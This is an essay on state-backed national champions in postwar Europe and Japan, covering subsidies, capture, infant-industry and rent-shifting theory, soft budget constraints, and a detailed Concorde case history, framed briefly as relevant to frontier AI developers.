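# National champions in Europe and Japan: what state backing achieved, how it escaped scrutiny, and what it suggests for frontier AI developers

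## What a national champion is and how governments back one

A national champion is a firm that a government selects and backs to represent the country in an industry it considers strategic. The backing can be money, guaranteed orders, protection from rivals or lenient regulation. Governments in Western Europe and Japan backed many such firms after the Second World War, in steel, cars, aircraft, computers and nuclear power. Some became world leaders, and Airbus is the usual example. Others, including most of Europe's computer makers, received public money for years but never caught up with their American rivals. Governments now give some of the same kinds of help to frontier AI developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models available. The record of the earlier champions is the main evidence on what such help tends to produce.

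Backing a national champion is a narrow part of industrial policy, which is government action intended to change which industries or firms grow. A government can train engineers, fund laboratories or cut taxes on research without choosing a company.

### Champions, state firms and big firms

Bill Baer of the Brookings Institution describes a champion as a large corporation that the state supports in the hope that it will compete better abroad. Guillou (2024), in *French Industrial Policy*, adds that the public considers a firm a champion only if its activity touches national pride or sovereignty. Vinci, a construction group, and Unibail, a property company, were both among the fifteen largest French multinationals by market value in 2019, but hardly anyone considers either a champion.

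State ownership does not by itself make a company a national champion. The French state was the majority shareholder in 85 companies in 2023, and a state may own a company only to keep a service such as the power grid running. A champion also does not have to belong to the state. The British government used research subsidies to encourage the 1968 merger of domestic firms that created ICL, its computer champion, as David Spector, Antoine Chapsal and Laurent Eymard recount in a background note for the OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009).

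It is harder to distinguish backing a champion from backing an industry. Economists call support "horizontal" when firms in any sector can claim it, and "vertical" when the government aims it at particular sectors. France's research tax credit, which nearly 20,000 companies use, is horizontal. A vertical policy can still leave open which firms in the sector will win. In electronics, the French state supported a single company, Sescosem, for years and failed. It then divided its money among several companies, and new microelectronics firms emerged in the 1980s. Both policies were vertical, but only the first backed a champion. Alvarez, Gallezot and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Past Industrial Policies*, a review for the French Treasury, treat the contrast as a lesson about competition.

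European Union law has a test for roughly the same boundary. "State aid" is the EU's term for public support that favours particular firms and may distort competition. According to Guillou, the support must go to businesses or their production, come from a public body, be selective, and affect competition in the market concerned. A tax cut for every company is not state aid because it is not selective. For loans and share purchases, officials ask whether a private investor would have put in the money on the same terms.

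### The tools

Most champions receive several kinds of help at once. The kinds differ in how they work and in who can see the cost.

Equity means the government buys or keeps shares in the firm. The firm gets capital it doesn't have to repay, and the government gets a vote and some power to obstruct a foreign takeover. The French state, for instance, holds about 11% of Airbus.

A grant pays part of the firm's costs outright, while a soft loan carries a lower interest rate or easier repayment terms than a bank would offer. France launched the Plan Calcul in 1966 to create a national computer industry, and under it the state paid 80% of research and development costs for the first three years. Some loans have to be repaid only if the product sells, so the public bears most of the risk of failure.

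Guaranteed public orders give the firm a known volume over which to spread its fixed costs, and a first customer it can point to when selling to others. France bought the first six Airbus aircraft in 1971. Guillou's condition, which governments have often ignored, is that the public buyer should be able to choose between suppliers and should not set requirements so demanding that no ordinary customer wants the product.

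Governments also arrange mergers. In 1967 the British government bought the country's fourteen largest steel companies and combined them into the British Steel Corporation. The reasoning is that size brings efficiency, which Spector, Chapsal and Eymard, in the OECD note, say depends on four assumptions: larger firms are more efficient, markets left alone don't produce firms that are large enough, firms have too little reason of their own to merge, and officials can tell which combinations will work. They find weak support for all four. Studies of mergers in Europe, the United States and Japan from the 1960s to the 1990s found little sign that the average merger created much value, and many large ones destroyed it. Shareholders had wanted most of those mergers, and a ministry, which usually knows less about the firms than their owners do, has no obvious reason to do better.

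Import and entry barriers keep foreign competitors out of the home market while the domestic firm learns. In the 1950s, Japan combined tariffs, import quotas and limits on foreign investment.

Supervision is lenient when a regulator does not investigate a firm, or enforce rules against it, as it would with others. Baer lists looser regulatory oversight among the ordinary benefits of champion status. The law sometimes allows such leniency. In many countries, for instance, the finance ministry may overrule the competition authority on a merger, according to the OECD note. Lenient supervision is the hardest kind of help to measure. Grants appear in budgets, and economists can estimate what a tariff costs buyers, but an inspection that nobody carried out leaves no record, and its consequences may stay hidden until something goes wrong.

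### Why governments turned to champions after 1945

European governments spent the decades after the Second World War trying to close the income gap with the United States and depend on it less (Tagliapietra and Veugelers, 2023). In a 1965 memorandum described in *How Planning Shaped Europe’s Postwar Industrial Transformation*, the European employers' confederation counted 306 American companies among the world's 500 largest, against 33 West German and 25 French ones. General Motors had a turnover of $14.64 billion and Renault $750 million. American firms were especially far ahead in aerospace, computers and electronics.

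Officials concluded from such figures that because the leading American firms were enormous, European firms had to become enormous too. Owen (2012), in *Industrial policy in Europe since the Second World War*, attributes British and French champion-building from the 1960s to this belief in scale and to worry about a "technology gap". The inference was shaky because American firms also had a huge home market, military and space contracts, and investors willing to fund new companies, and merging British or French firms supplied none of these.

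Governments also backed these industries to avoid military dependence on other countries. A country that buys its reactors, aircraft and computers abroad needs another government's permission to keep getting them. France began its large state-led projects, including nuclear power and the Plan Calcul, for defence and economic security, and gave them a general economic purpose only in the 1970s. The military motive mattered much less in Japan. Alvarez and colleagues point out that Japan first targeted established industries with room to grow, such as cars, chemicals and shipbuilding, and moved to electronics and computing later.

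Capital was scarce everywhere at first, so governments rationed it. France nationalised its central bank and the main deposit banks in 1945, which let the Treasury influence which projects got credit and on what terms. Japan was short of foreign currency, so companies needed official approval to license foreign technology, and those approved were guaranteed the currency to pay for it. Once the shortages had passed, these powers gave governments a convenient way to favour particular companies.

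West Germany fits the pattern least well. Its federal government officially rejected intervention in particular industries, partly in reaction to the Nazi war economy and to planning in East Germany, but it intervened when pressed. A 1952 law made industry raise one billion Deutschmarks for mining, iron, energy, water and railways, and from the 1960s Bonn supported computing, nuclear power and civil aircraft. Britain's government had ambitious plans for industry but few ways to carry them out. Its Industrial Reorganisation Corporation, founded in 1966, could lend money, take shares and promote mergers up to a ceiling of £150 million, but the government could not direct bank credit towards its announced priorities as France's did.

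### The French Treasury's comparison of eight countries

The review by Alvarez and colleagues, published in February 2025, covers China, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States between 1945 and 2000. Most of these governments targeted particular sectors until the 1980s. The wealthier ones then shifted towards horizontal support, which does not favour particular sectors, because economists had come to see targeting as costly and because European competition rules, and later world trade rules, restricted it.

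France stood out for relying on a few large firms. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, its main instrument was the "large project", in which the state coordinated research, finance and purchasing around one technology and left the execution to a handful of companies, often monopolies and often partly nationalised. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) also promoted mergers, because it believed too much competition left firms too small, but the sectors that later succeeded in export markets still had fierce competition at home.

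Alvarez and colleagues identify four conditions that favoured success. First, there was a credible market or a government prepared to be the main customer. Second, firms faced competition or strict performance targets, with clear rules for ending the aid. Third, officials waited until late to choose between rival technologies. Fourth, the country already had relevant research and trained people. The Plan Calcul fell short on several of these conditions. The state relied on a few large firms, whose computers were incompatible with IBM's and failed to attract private customers. France abandoned the plan in 1975.

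The conditions are plausible, but the method behind them is weak. The review sorts cases by outcome and then looks for what the successes shared, without estimating what would have happened without the policy (the counterfactual). It is also not a disinterested source, since it closes by presenting France 2030, the French government's €54 billion investment plan, as an application of its lessons. Its verdicts also depend on the date of the evidence. It classes Airbus, which France and Germany launched together, as a success, but cites a 1993 study to conclude that German support for civil aviation and other new technologies had little effect. Airbus posted its first operating profit only in 1991, after two decades, so anyone judging it in 1985 would have had good grounds to call it a failure.

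### Capture, in both directions

Capture occurs when public decisions shift toward the interests of the firm they are supposed to direct or supervise. Champion policies are prone to it because the ministry depends on the firm for information about its costs, technology and real prospects. The economist Dani Rodrik has written that industrial policy is "as much about eliciting information from the private sector" as about carrying out the right measures. Officials therefore need to work closely with the company, which also helps it influence their decisions.

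Capture is difficult to recognise from outside. In 1969 France had to choose a reactor design for its nuclear programme. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted the French design it had developed. EDF, the powerful state electricity monopoly that would build and run the plants, wanted an American design that other countries had already tried. The government sided with EDF, and by most accounts the decision was a good one. EDF's success is weak evidence of capture, which depends on whether officials could have checked the firm's advice and refused it.

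Politicians also influence the firms they back. Italy is the clearest case. Its state holding company IRI and state energy group ENI did well in the 1950s under competent managers with considerable freedom. From the late 1960s, political parties installed their own appointees, and the groups took over failing companies and built large plants in the south with so few local suppliers that Italians called them "cathedrals in the desert". Spector, Chapsal and Eymard attribute many champions' failures to such politicised governance. Prestige makes the problem worse. Baer observes that governments present champions as proof of national strength, and a minister who has done that will find it awkward to close one down. Managers who see this may come to expect someone else to cover their losses, which economists call a soft budget constraint.

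A national champion that steers the state may be well run and very profitable, at the expense of taxpayers, customers or public safety. One that politicians steer is more likely to lose money, because it has to support jobs, factories or technologies it would not have chosen. Fixing one problem can worsen the other, since giving managers more independence protects them from ministers but leaves officials knowing less about what the company is doing.

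### Four meanings of success

People who disagree about whether a champion succeeded are often using different standards. The simplest is whether the policy produced a competitive firm. Alvarez and colleagues use this standard for ordinary markets, where the firm must win customers and keep them after the support ends. But governments like to pick firms that are already strong, so a subsidized firm's strength is weak evidence that the subsidy caused it. Guillou thinks public policy rarely creates a champion from nothing, and that most grow out of existing companies during an industry's restructuring.

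Taxpayers may ask instead whether they got their money back through repaid loans, dividends or the sale of shares, after allowing for the years they waited. A firm can dominate its market and still fail this test. Garcia Calvo and Hancké (2025), in *When does industrial policy fail and when can it succeed*, include cost in their definition of success, which requires durable competitive advantages "that justify the investment incurred".

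A wider standard is the country's overall gain. This includes the firm's profits, including any that a subsidy shifts from foreign rivals, and the skills and knowledge that spread to other companies, minus what customers lose through higher prices and what the same money and engineers would have produced elsewhere. These parts can conflict. The OECD note cites a theoretical result by the economists Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro that a merger whose only benefit is to move production into cheaper plants will raise prices, even if the owners gain more than the customers lose. Employment is also a poor guide because champions grow abroad. By Guillou's figures, large French multinationals have an average of 55% of their staff outside France.

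Security of supply differs most from the other standards because a policy can meet it while losing money. A government that wants electricity, missiles or satellites that no foreign power can cut off may knowingly pay more than the world price. France installed three quarters of its present nuclear capacity in ten years. Alvarez and colleagues call the programme a success in terms of capacity and sovereignty, so their claim would hold even if imported fuel had been cheaper.

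Much of the disagreement about the overall record comes from these differences, so conflicting judgments of the same steelworks could both be right. Owen, who gives weight to the cost to taxpayers, finds that European attempts to build champions generally failed, with Airbus a notable exception. Grabas and Nützenadel (2013), in *Industrial Policies in Europe in Historical Perspective*, examine all kinds of industrial policy across whole economies. They conclude that intervention helped growth during the boom that ended in the early 1970s but often misallocated resources over the longer run.

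## What economic theory predicts for a protected firm

Economists have arguments both for and against sheltering a firm from competition or paying part of its costs, and both sets can be right about the same firm. Two arguments favour support. A new industry may need time to learn, and in a world market with room for very few firms, a subsidy may win profits that would otherwise go abroad. The arguments against support mostly concern what happens after it begins. The government may be unable to stop paying, and the officials who supervise the firm may start protecting it.

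### Time to learn

According to the infant-industry argument, a new industry may be unable to compete with established foreign firms at first, even though it could match them after some years of practice. Temporary protection gives it those years. Alexander Hamilton made the case in 1791, and Friedrich List took it up in the nineteenth century. John Stuart Mill and Charles Francis Bastable later added conditions that economists now treat as two tests. Mill's test is that the industry must eventually survive foreign competition without help, and Bastable's is that the later benefits must repay the cost of the protection, after discounting for the wait.

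An industry can pass Mill's test but fail Bastable's. The American tinplate industry grew up behind a late nineteenth-century tariff and became a standard example of successful protection. The economic historian Douglas Irwin later found that the tariff had sped up the industry's development but that the protection "does not pass a cost-benefit test", in a passage quoted by FEE, a free-market foundation.

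Neither test explains why private investors would not pay for the learning. A firm that expects to be profitable in ten years can borrow or sell shares to cover its early losses. Melitz (2005), in *When and how should infant industries be protected?*, answers that the learning has to be external to the firm, meaning that what one company discovers also lowers its competitors' costs. Each company then produces less than would be best for the industry as a whole. This weakens the argument for a national champion, because a firm with no domestic competitors keeps most of the benefit of what it learns and has good reason to pay for it. The argument still applies to knowledge that spreads to suppliers and other industries, and perhaps to projects too large or too slow for private lenders.

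Melitz also works out how large the help should be. In his model, an industry's costs fall as its total output accumulates, until there is nothing left to learn. The best subsidy per unit is never larger than the gap between today's cost and the eventual one. If a product costs 120 to make now and will cost 100 when the industry matures, the subsidy should not exceed 20, and it should be zero by the time the cost reaches 100. To lower the subsidy at the right pace, officials must find out how fast the industry is learning, and by then the firms that benefit may have enough political influence to block the cut. For this reason, Melitz finds that a fixed limit on imports can sometimes work better, although economists usually prefer subsidies to import barriers. As domestic costs fall, domestic firms win more customers and the limit protects them less, without a new decision by officials.

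A firm also knows its own costs better than the government does, so one that has already become competitive can hide this and keep collecting the subsidy. *Private Information and Optimal Infant Industry Protection* (Ravikumar, Riezman and Zhang, 2025) models how a government should respond. In the model, the government rewards the industry for reporting that its costs have fallen, and pays more for an early report than for a late one. It also provides support that starts high and falls over time, which makes hiding lower costs less profitable.

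If the government could observe costs directly, it would keep support steady until the industry succeeded, and the industry eventually would. When it can't observe them, even the best policy leaves some chance that the industry never becomes competitive. One champion's failure is therefore weak evidence that backing it was a mistake at the time. The model also assumes that the government can announce a schedule of cuts at the start and keep to it, which critics of champions doubt.

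### Winning profits from a foreign rival

In the early 1980s the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer developed a second argument, now known as rent shifting. In some industries the world market supports so few firms that they earn more than a normal return. A government that helps its own firm take a foreign firm's place can shift those extra profits to its own country. *Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman 1987) reduces the idea to a game between two firms.

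Boeing and Airbus each decide whether to build a 150-seat aircraft. All the customers are in other countries, so Europe's gain is Airbus's profit minus any subsidy. A firm earns 100 if it builds alone, but each loses 5 if both build. In the table, Boeing's profit comes first and Airbus's second.

| | Both build | Only Boeing builds | Only Airbus builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | −5, −5 | 100, 0 | 0, 100 |
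| Airbus receives 10 if it builds | −5, 5 | 100, 0 | 0, 110 |
| Airbus receives 10, and Boeing has lower costs | 5, 5 | 125, 0 | 0, 110 |

Suppose Boeing has a head start and can commit first. Without a subsidy, it builds, knowing that Airbus would lose 5 by following and will stay out. Now suppose that before Boeing commits, European governments promise Airbus 10 if it builds, whatever Boeing does. Airbus would earn 5 even in a shared market, so it will build. Boeing would then lose 5 by building, so it stays out. Airbus earns 110, including 10 from taxpayers. Europe is 100 better off, and the United States loses the 100 that Boeing would have earned.

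The subsidy benefits Europe only if Boeing leaves the market. Macmillan's *High-Technology Export Subsidies*, a textbook chapter, reworks the game with lower costs for Boeing, so that it earns 5 in a shared market and 125 alone. A promised subsidy of 10 still brings Airbus in, but Boeing stays because it would rather earn 5 than nothing. Airbus makes a profit of 5 after receiving 10, so Europe loses 5 overall. The chapter itself uses a subsidy of 25, which raises Airbus's profit but leaves Europe's loss at 5, because the extra money only moves from European taxpayers to a European firm.

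Officials cannot tell which version of the game they are in without knowing how Boeing would fare in a shared market, and that depends on a foreign company's private accounts. With Krugman's numbers, they could reasonably subsidize without knowing. The possible gain is twenty times the possible loss, so the subsidy would be a good bet even with only about one chance in twenty of keeping Boeing out. But Krugman chose his numbers to make the logic clear. A real airliner costs billions to develop, and two firms that split the market may each fail to recover much of that.

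Krugman had helped to create the trade theory behind this argument, but he still thought free trade was the better rule of thumb. Economists had no reliable way to predict how a few large firms would respond to one another. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman had shown that the government should subsidise exports if firms compete by choosing how much to produce, but tax exports if firms compete by setting prices. The game also assumes that only one firm can make money. If the market has room for four or five, newcomers compete the extra profits away and the subsidy goes to foreign customers as lower prices. At home, the favoured firm bids up the price of engineers and capital, which hurts other exporters.

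Foreign governments can also retaliate. Krugman's example is telecommunications equipment in Europe, where state-owned firms favoured national suppliers and no country achieved the scale that the whole European market would have allowed. He also thought governments would struggle to justify support by pointing to knowledge that spreads from one firm to others. Nobody knew whether a dollar of semiconductor research brought other firms ten cents of benefit or ten dollars, and much of the knowledge crosses borders, since engineers can take apart a foreign product as easily as a domestic one.

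Contrary to the game's prediction, subsidising Airbus's first aircraft, the A300, did not keep Boeing out of the market, as Baldwin and Krugman (1988) point out in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*. The A300 had no close competitor when deliveries began in 1974, but Boeing began delivering its 767 in 1982. Baldwin and Krugman analyse the periods before and after the 767's arrival separately. In the first, governments paid for a product that no private firm would have made, so airlines everywhere gained and only the countries that paid could lose. In the second, two firms shared the market and prices fell. The United States lost because it was a net exporter of such aircraft. Europe could have gained or lost, and any gain would have come from cheaper aircraft, since Airbus had not captured Boeing's profits.

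### Why governments keep paying

The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term "soft budget constraint" for firms in socialist economies. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) defines the constraint as softer the more likely an outside rescue seems, whether through a subsidy, a tax exemption or cheap credit. A firm can therefore have a soft budget constraint before it has received any rescue. The expectation alone makes it less efficient and less responsive to prices, so counting bailouts will miss part of the effect.

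Kornai's idea didn't explain why a government that wants to be strict gives in. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, show that this can happen without weakness or political pressure. In their model, a lender can't tell good projects from poor ones at the start. In a made-up example, a good project costs 10, finishes in one period and makes a profit. A poor one costs 10 in the first period and another 10 in the second, and then returns 15.

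No lender would knowingly spend 20 to get 15, but this one discovers that the project is poor only after spending the first 10. Stopping then would lose the lender 10, while spending another 10 and collecting 15 would lose it only 5, so it finishes the project. The manager expected this and applied for the money because a finished project brings perks, experience and reputation. An abandoned project would have left the manager worse off, so managers with poor projects would not have applied if they had believed the lender would stop halfway. The lender finishes a poor project at a loss whenever the final return is greater than the cost of finishing it but less than the total cost.

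Spreading the money among several lenders can make the threat believable. If the first lender has only 10 to lend, the second 10 must come from another lender, which can't see how carefully the first has supervised the project and wants a share of the return. The first lender then keeps only part of the benefit of good supervision, so it supervises less. The project might then return 9 instead of 15, and nobody will pay 10 to finish it. Managers of poor projects expect this, so they don't apply.

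A government has no such limit, because it can always find the next 10. Caring about everyone's welfare makes the problem worse, because the state then also counts the manager's benefit from carrying on. If that benefit is worth 3, the state may spend a further 10 to finish a project that would return only 8. Ministers who also count jobs in a particular region would be even more lenient.

In this model, finishing the poor project is the right decision once the first 10 has been spent, and the mistake was starting it. A government should stop paying for a loss-making aircraft only if the remaining cost exceeds the remaining benefit, so evidence that it kept paying doesn't by itself show that it should have stopped. Strictness also has a drawback, because lenders who can't commit to a second round of funding turn away slow projects that would have been very profitable. Dewatripont and Maskin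 thought this might help explain why large German and Japanese companies, which borrowed from banks with long-standing ties to them, seemed less short-sighted than British and American ones.

*Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* (Guriev, 2017) adds the career incentives of the official in charge. In the model, a politician who sincerely wants the public good rewards the official overseeing a state firm when the firm does well. If the firm fails, closing or selling it would reveal the failure and end any hope of a bonus, so the official presents the firm as sound and approves more investment in case it recovers. The result holds only under some conditions, and the model concerns state-owned firms, but an official whose reputation rests on a privately owned champion has much the same reason to hide bad news.

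The expectation of rescue also harms other firms. A company that can't go bankrupt can pay more for workers and capital, and private competitors have to match what it pays. Guriev calls this a "bailout tax". State firms may end up larger and more profitable than better-run private firms, so a champion's profits are poor evidence that it is efficient.

### Why supervisors go easy

The theory of capture goes back to a 1971 article by George Stigler on who benefits when the state regulates an industry. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Winning favourable rules takes lobbying, campaign money and jobs for former politicians. According to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago centre named after Stigler, he took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that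 small groups organise for such work more easily than large ones. Producers are few, well informed and have a lot at stake, while consumers are many and most know little about the rules. Stigler concluded that "as a rule" industries acquire their own regulation and that it mainly benefits them.

That claim was too strong. A later ProMarket essay lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that the evidence of political distortion is overwhelming but rejects the conclusion that regulation always does more harm than the problem it addresses.

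Stigler's reasoning applies especially to a champion, because a single firm does not have to organise with others. Competing firms also have an interest in telling the regulator about one another's failings, but a champion may have no domestic competitor to do so.

In the early 1990s the French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled regulatory capture as a problem of hidden information. A legislature sets what a firm receives but can't see its costs, so it relies on an agency to investigate. Sometimes the agency finds proof that the firm's costs are low. The legislature would pay the firm less if it saw this proof, so the firm would spend up to the amount it stands to lose to buy the agency's silence, perhaps by offering officials jobs later. The risk of capture therefore grows with that amount. To reduce the risk, the legislature can reward the agency for reporting low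 costs, or it can change the terms so that the firm gains less by hiding them.

A champion could lose a great deal from an honest report, because the state may have built a national programme around the firm. The remedies are also harder to apply. Laffont and Tirole assume that the legislature wants to know the truth, but a government that owns a champion, or has praised it for years, may prefer not to know. Their model is also about costs and payments, and Stigler was writing about money, prices and the entry of competitors. Applying either to safety inspections or accounting checks would need separate evidence.

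### Choosing projects and ending them

In his 2005 essay *National and European Champions*, Seabright argued that the common objection to industrial policy, that governments can't pick winners, is the wrong one. He knew of no rigorous evidence that politicians choose projects worse than private executives do. Politicians are certainly biased towards projects that are large, attract press attention and face little competition. They also favour high technology even where the region lacks the skilled workers it needs, and they overlook how one project affects others. But Seabright pointed to Enron, WorldCom and Vivendi Universal as proof that executives can be just as vain and short-sighted. His claim is modest, because the lack of evidence doesn't show that politicians choose as well as executives.

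He did see two important differences. First, anyone can start a private project, including people who don't yet have a company, while established firms tend to get hold of public money. According to one study he cites, new firms accounted for almost all of the American stock market's recovery in the 1980s and 1990s. Second, private investors withdraw after a failure, sometimes too soon, while politicians, under pressure from voters and lobbyists, seldom close a project until its failure has become spectacular.

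Seabright thought this mattered so much because of new research on how productivity grows. Richard Disney, Jonathan Haskel and Ylva Heden had studied British manufacturing plants from 1980 to 1992. Half of the growth in labour productivity came from more productive plants replacing less productive ones, and the other half from improvements inside plants. For total factor productivity, which takes account of capital as well as labour, replacement contributed 80 to 90%. Much of this replacement took place within companies that owned several plants. These companies opened good plants and closed bad ones only when they faced serious competition, and otherwise tended to stagnate.

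Closing firms with poor results helps only if poor results are a sign of a weak firm. Seabright and two colleagues found that conditions in the former Soviet Union were so turbulent that firms which restructured a great deal did no better on average than firms which hardly changed. Seabright therefore wanted governments to provide stability, education and infrastructure, and to let projects fail.

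The plant data show how much productivity growth comes from replacement, but they don't measure how often politicians refuse to end a failed project. For that, Seabright relied on general reasoning about elections and lobbying, so most of the evidence has to come from the case histories.

He made an exception for aircraft. Drawing on the economist John Sutton, he listed three traits of aerospace: fixed costs are high, the cost of each aircraft falls significantly as output grows, and products differ less from one another than in other advanced industries such as cars or precision instruments. Airlines want to carry a given number of people a given distance, safely, reasonably fast and on as little fuel as possible. A newcomer therefore knows roughly what to build, but it must keep spending until it sells enough to bring costs down. This makes commitment more important than flexibility, and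 a soft budget constraint may even help.

Few industries are like this. The United States had 300 independent carmakers in 1900, and 297 of them did not last long into the new century. A ministry that chose one champion in 1900 would probably have chosen a firm that could not last on its own, and its support might have kept that firm in business.

Even in aerospace, the traits don't guarantee success. Concorde failed commercially, which Seabright blamed partly on bad luck and partly on engineers who had not designed it around customers. Governments were patient with both Concorde and Airbus, and it is hard to tell which of the two a programme will resemble while its losses are still growing.

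Seabright feared that most champions would prove "too prestigious to fail". IBM could sell its personal-computer business to a Chinese buyer in 2004, but he found it hard to imagine an Airbus that no longer made aircraft. He thought everyone would still be using mainframes if national champions had dominated computing in the 1970s. That is a guess, but we can partly check it against the history of Europe's own computer champions.

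### Five predictions

Taken together, these theories suggest five outcomes to look for in the record of real champions.

1. The firm builds a real capability. Money, guaranteed sales and time ought to be enough for that in most industries, so a firm that still can't make a product customers would choose after many years of help counts heavily against the policy. A firm that can make one has not thereby passed Bastable's test.
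2. Aid outlasts its purpose. The evidence would be support that continues after the firm has become competitive, or after the date when the government had promised to end it.
3. Failed projects continue. Cost overruns are not enough to show this. The government must have gone on paying when its own figures showed that finishing would cost more than it would bring in.
4. Rivals stay out. Foreign firms may give up the market, as Boeing does in Krugman's game, although the real Boeing did not when it faced the A300. Domestic firms may never start, because they would have to compete for staff and capital with a company that can't go bankrupt.
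5. Supervisors become lenient. To establish this, someone has to compare how a regulator treated the champion with how it treated other firms, or find out from the regulator's own files what it knew and chose not to act on.

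## Concorde: a project its sponsors could not stop

Concorde was a supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed under a 1962 treaty. It carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but only the two countries' state airlines bought it. British ministers doubted from the start that it would pay. Between 1964 and 1974 they considered cancelling it every three to six months, according to Philip Jones, one of the officials who ran the project. Britain has since opened its Cabinet papers, so historians can see what ministers knew each time they decided to carry on.

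### A treaty without an exit

The idea for Concorde came from government engineers. In 1956 the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a state laboratory, began leading a committee of ministries, airlines and aircraft firms. In 1959 the committee recommended building a supersonic airliner for the Atlantic. It forecast a development cost of £75–95 million and sales of 150 to 500 aircraft. Nick Gardner, who later prepared the ministry's cost estimates, recalled that the committee had no economists. His account appears in *Concorde*, edited by Kenneth Owen (2002), which combines a short history with officials' testimony and reprinted Cabinet papers.

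By November 1962 the Cabinet had a much gloomier forecast. A committee of ministers under R. A. Butler estimated that development would cost £150 million, give or take £20 million, and thought the figure more likely to rise than fall. It expected sales of "substantially less than 170". Most of its members thought the likely economic return could not justify the project. The manufacturers wanted the state to pay for all development, and BOAC, the state airline, would have preferred to wait and see which supersonic aircraft turned out best. The Cabinet approved the project anyway. Peter Baldwin, an official who was in the room, remembered Prime Minister Harold Macmillan settling the matter by saying he would not let de Gaulle do it alone.

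The treaty's seven short articles commit the two governments to share the work, spending and proceeds equally, but they include no spending limit, no stage at which either side could reconsider, and no way to leave. This was deliberate. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, said her colleagues had pointed out how odd the omission was and were told that the French usually backed out. Aubrey Jones, the minister who first proposed the joint project to France, said he had wanted a foreign partner partly because the Treasury would then find it harder to cancel the project. British ministers wanted to commit the French and their own Treasury, but the treaty also constrained later ministers.

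### Attempts to leave

The Labour government that took office in October 1964 intended to cancel Concorde, and within ten days it announced that it wanted to re-examine the project. The French stood by the treaty, and the British government's lawyers advised that France would win at the International Court in The Hague, with damages of perhaps £200 million. Britain would have had to compensate France for its losses, so it would have paid half the bill for an entirely French aircraft. The government gave up trying to cancel the project in January 1965.

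The French threat to sue kept Britain in the project, though it may have been a bluff. Roy Jenkins, then aviation minister, later heard from senior sources that the French government had been about to accept cancellation, but he could not verify this. M. J. Michell, a British official, understood that the French ministry's lawyers had expected to lose in court. Handel Davies, who dealt with French officials at the time, however, thought the French would have sued.

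In June 1966 the Cabinet Secretary, Burke Trend, told the prime minister that Britain had spent about £40 million of a share that would probably reach £250 million. Sales might return £35 million at best. The Treasury would be spending another £210 million to get back at most a sixth of it, which would have been a strong reason to stop if there had been no treaty with France. But in January 1968 ministers estimated that cancelling would save about £200 million, while Britain might owe damages of £200 million to France and £50 million to its own manufacturers.

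The best chance to cancel Concorde came in the summer of 1970, after Edward Heath's Conservatives won an election. In *When Missions Fail*, Kelsey (2023) traced the decision through records in the National Archives. Officials at the Ministry of Technology told their minister, Geoffrey Rippon, that Concorde was not an economic project and that scrapping it would save about £150 million. They also warned that waiting for the 1971 test flights would commit the government for good, because it would have spent so much more by then. Officials at the Board of Trade, which was responsible for the state airlines, told their minister to argue for cancellation. Neither minister passed this advice on. Rippon told the Cabinet that it was too early to judge, and the Board of Trade's paper avoided the question. In November 1971, Heath's new policy unit called Concorde "a commercial disaster" but advised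 continuing for political reasons.

### What it cost and who took it

The table shows official estimates of the development cost, which the two countries shared. A government answer in Hansard (1974), the record of parliamentary proceedings, restated the estimates in 1962 prices. The figure for the outcome is from Gardner.

| Date of estimate | As announced (£ million) | In 1962 prices (£ million) |
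|---|---|---|
| November 1962 | 150–170 | 150–170 |
| 1964 | 275 | 250 |
| January 1970 | 730 | 478 |
| October 1970 | 825 | 523 |
| December 1973 | 1,065 | 575 |
| Outcome | about 1,100 | – |

The announced estimates rose six- or sevenfold, but much of that was inflation, and in constant prices the cost was about three and a half times the first estimate. When the estimate reached £730 million, ministers attributed £250 million to pay, prices and devaluation, according to Hansard (1969). The remaining increase of more than £300 million came from design changes and underestimating the work. These figures exclude the cost of building the aircraft for sale. Kenneth Owen reports a total cost to public funds of over £1,700 million, of which British taxpayers paid about £880 million.

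By 1967 sixteen airlines had reserved 74 places in the delivery queue. These were not purchases, and George Edwards, who ran the British airframe company, called them "phoney orders". At the end of January 1973 Pan American and TWA gave up their places, and the other airlines soon followed. The manufacturers asked for another £150 million to develop a quieter, longer-range version. British officials did not believe that version would sell either, and advised spending the minimum needed to bring the existing aircraft into service.

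By early 1974 a joint committee of British and French officials had agreed that the market for Concorde had virtually disappeared. Denza recalled that British lawyers now thought the country could leave the treaty without losing in court. In July, however, Prime Minister Harold Wilson and President Giscard d'Estaing agreed to finish sixteen production aircraft and build no more. They reached the agreement in fifteen minutes, according to Ken Binning, who then ran the British side of the project. Fourteen of the sixteen went into airline service, seven with each state airline.

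British Airways, BOAC's successor, paid about £164 million for its first five Concordes. In 1979 the government wrote off that cost in return for 80% of any future surplus from Concorde, and the airline got two unsold aircraft for a nominal price. No surplus appeared, and in 1984 British Airways paid £16.5 million for the stock of spare parts and its release from the agreement, and took over the support costs. Concorde then made an operating profit, partly because the airline raised the fare to what market research showed passengers already thought it was. The profit shows that people would pay to fly on Concorde, but it excluded nearly all the cost of the aircraft.

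### Henderson's explanation

David Henderson, who had been chief economist at the Ministry of Aviation in the 1960s, made a cost-benefit analysis of Concorde and the Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor, a British nuclear design that no other country bought, in *Two British Errors* (Henderson, 1977). He estimated a loss to the country of £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, which Kelsey converts to about £33 billion in 2023 prices. This figure covers both projects, so it overstates the loss on Concorde alone.

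Henderson gave two reasons for the errors. State engineers who favoured the projects monopolised the advice ministers received. British departments also habitually kept information to themselves and gave advice anonymously, so no official had to answer for being wrong.

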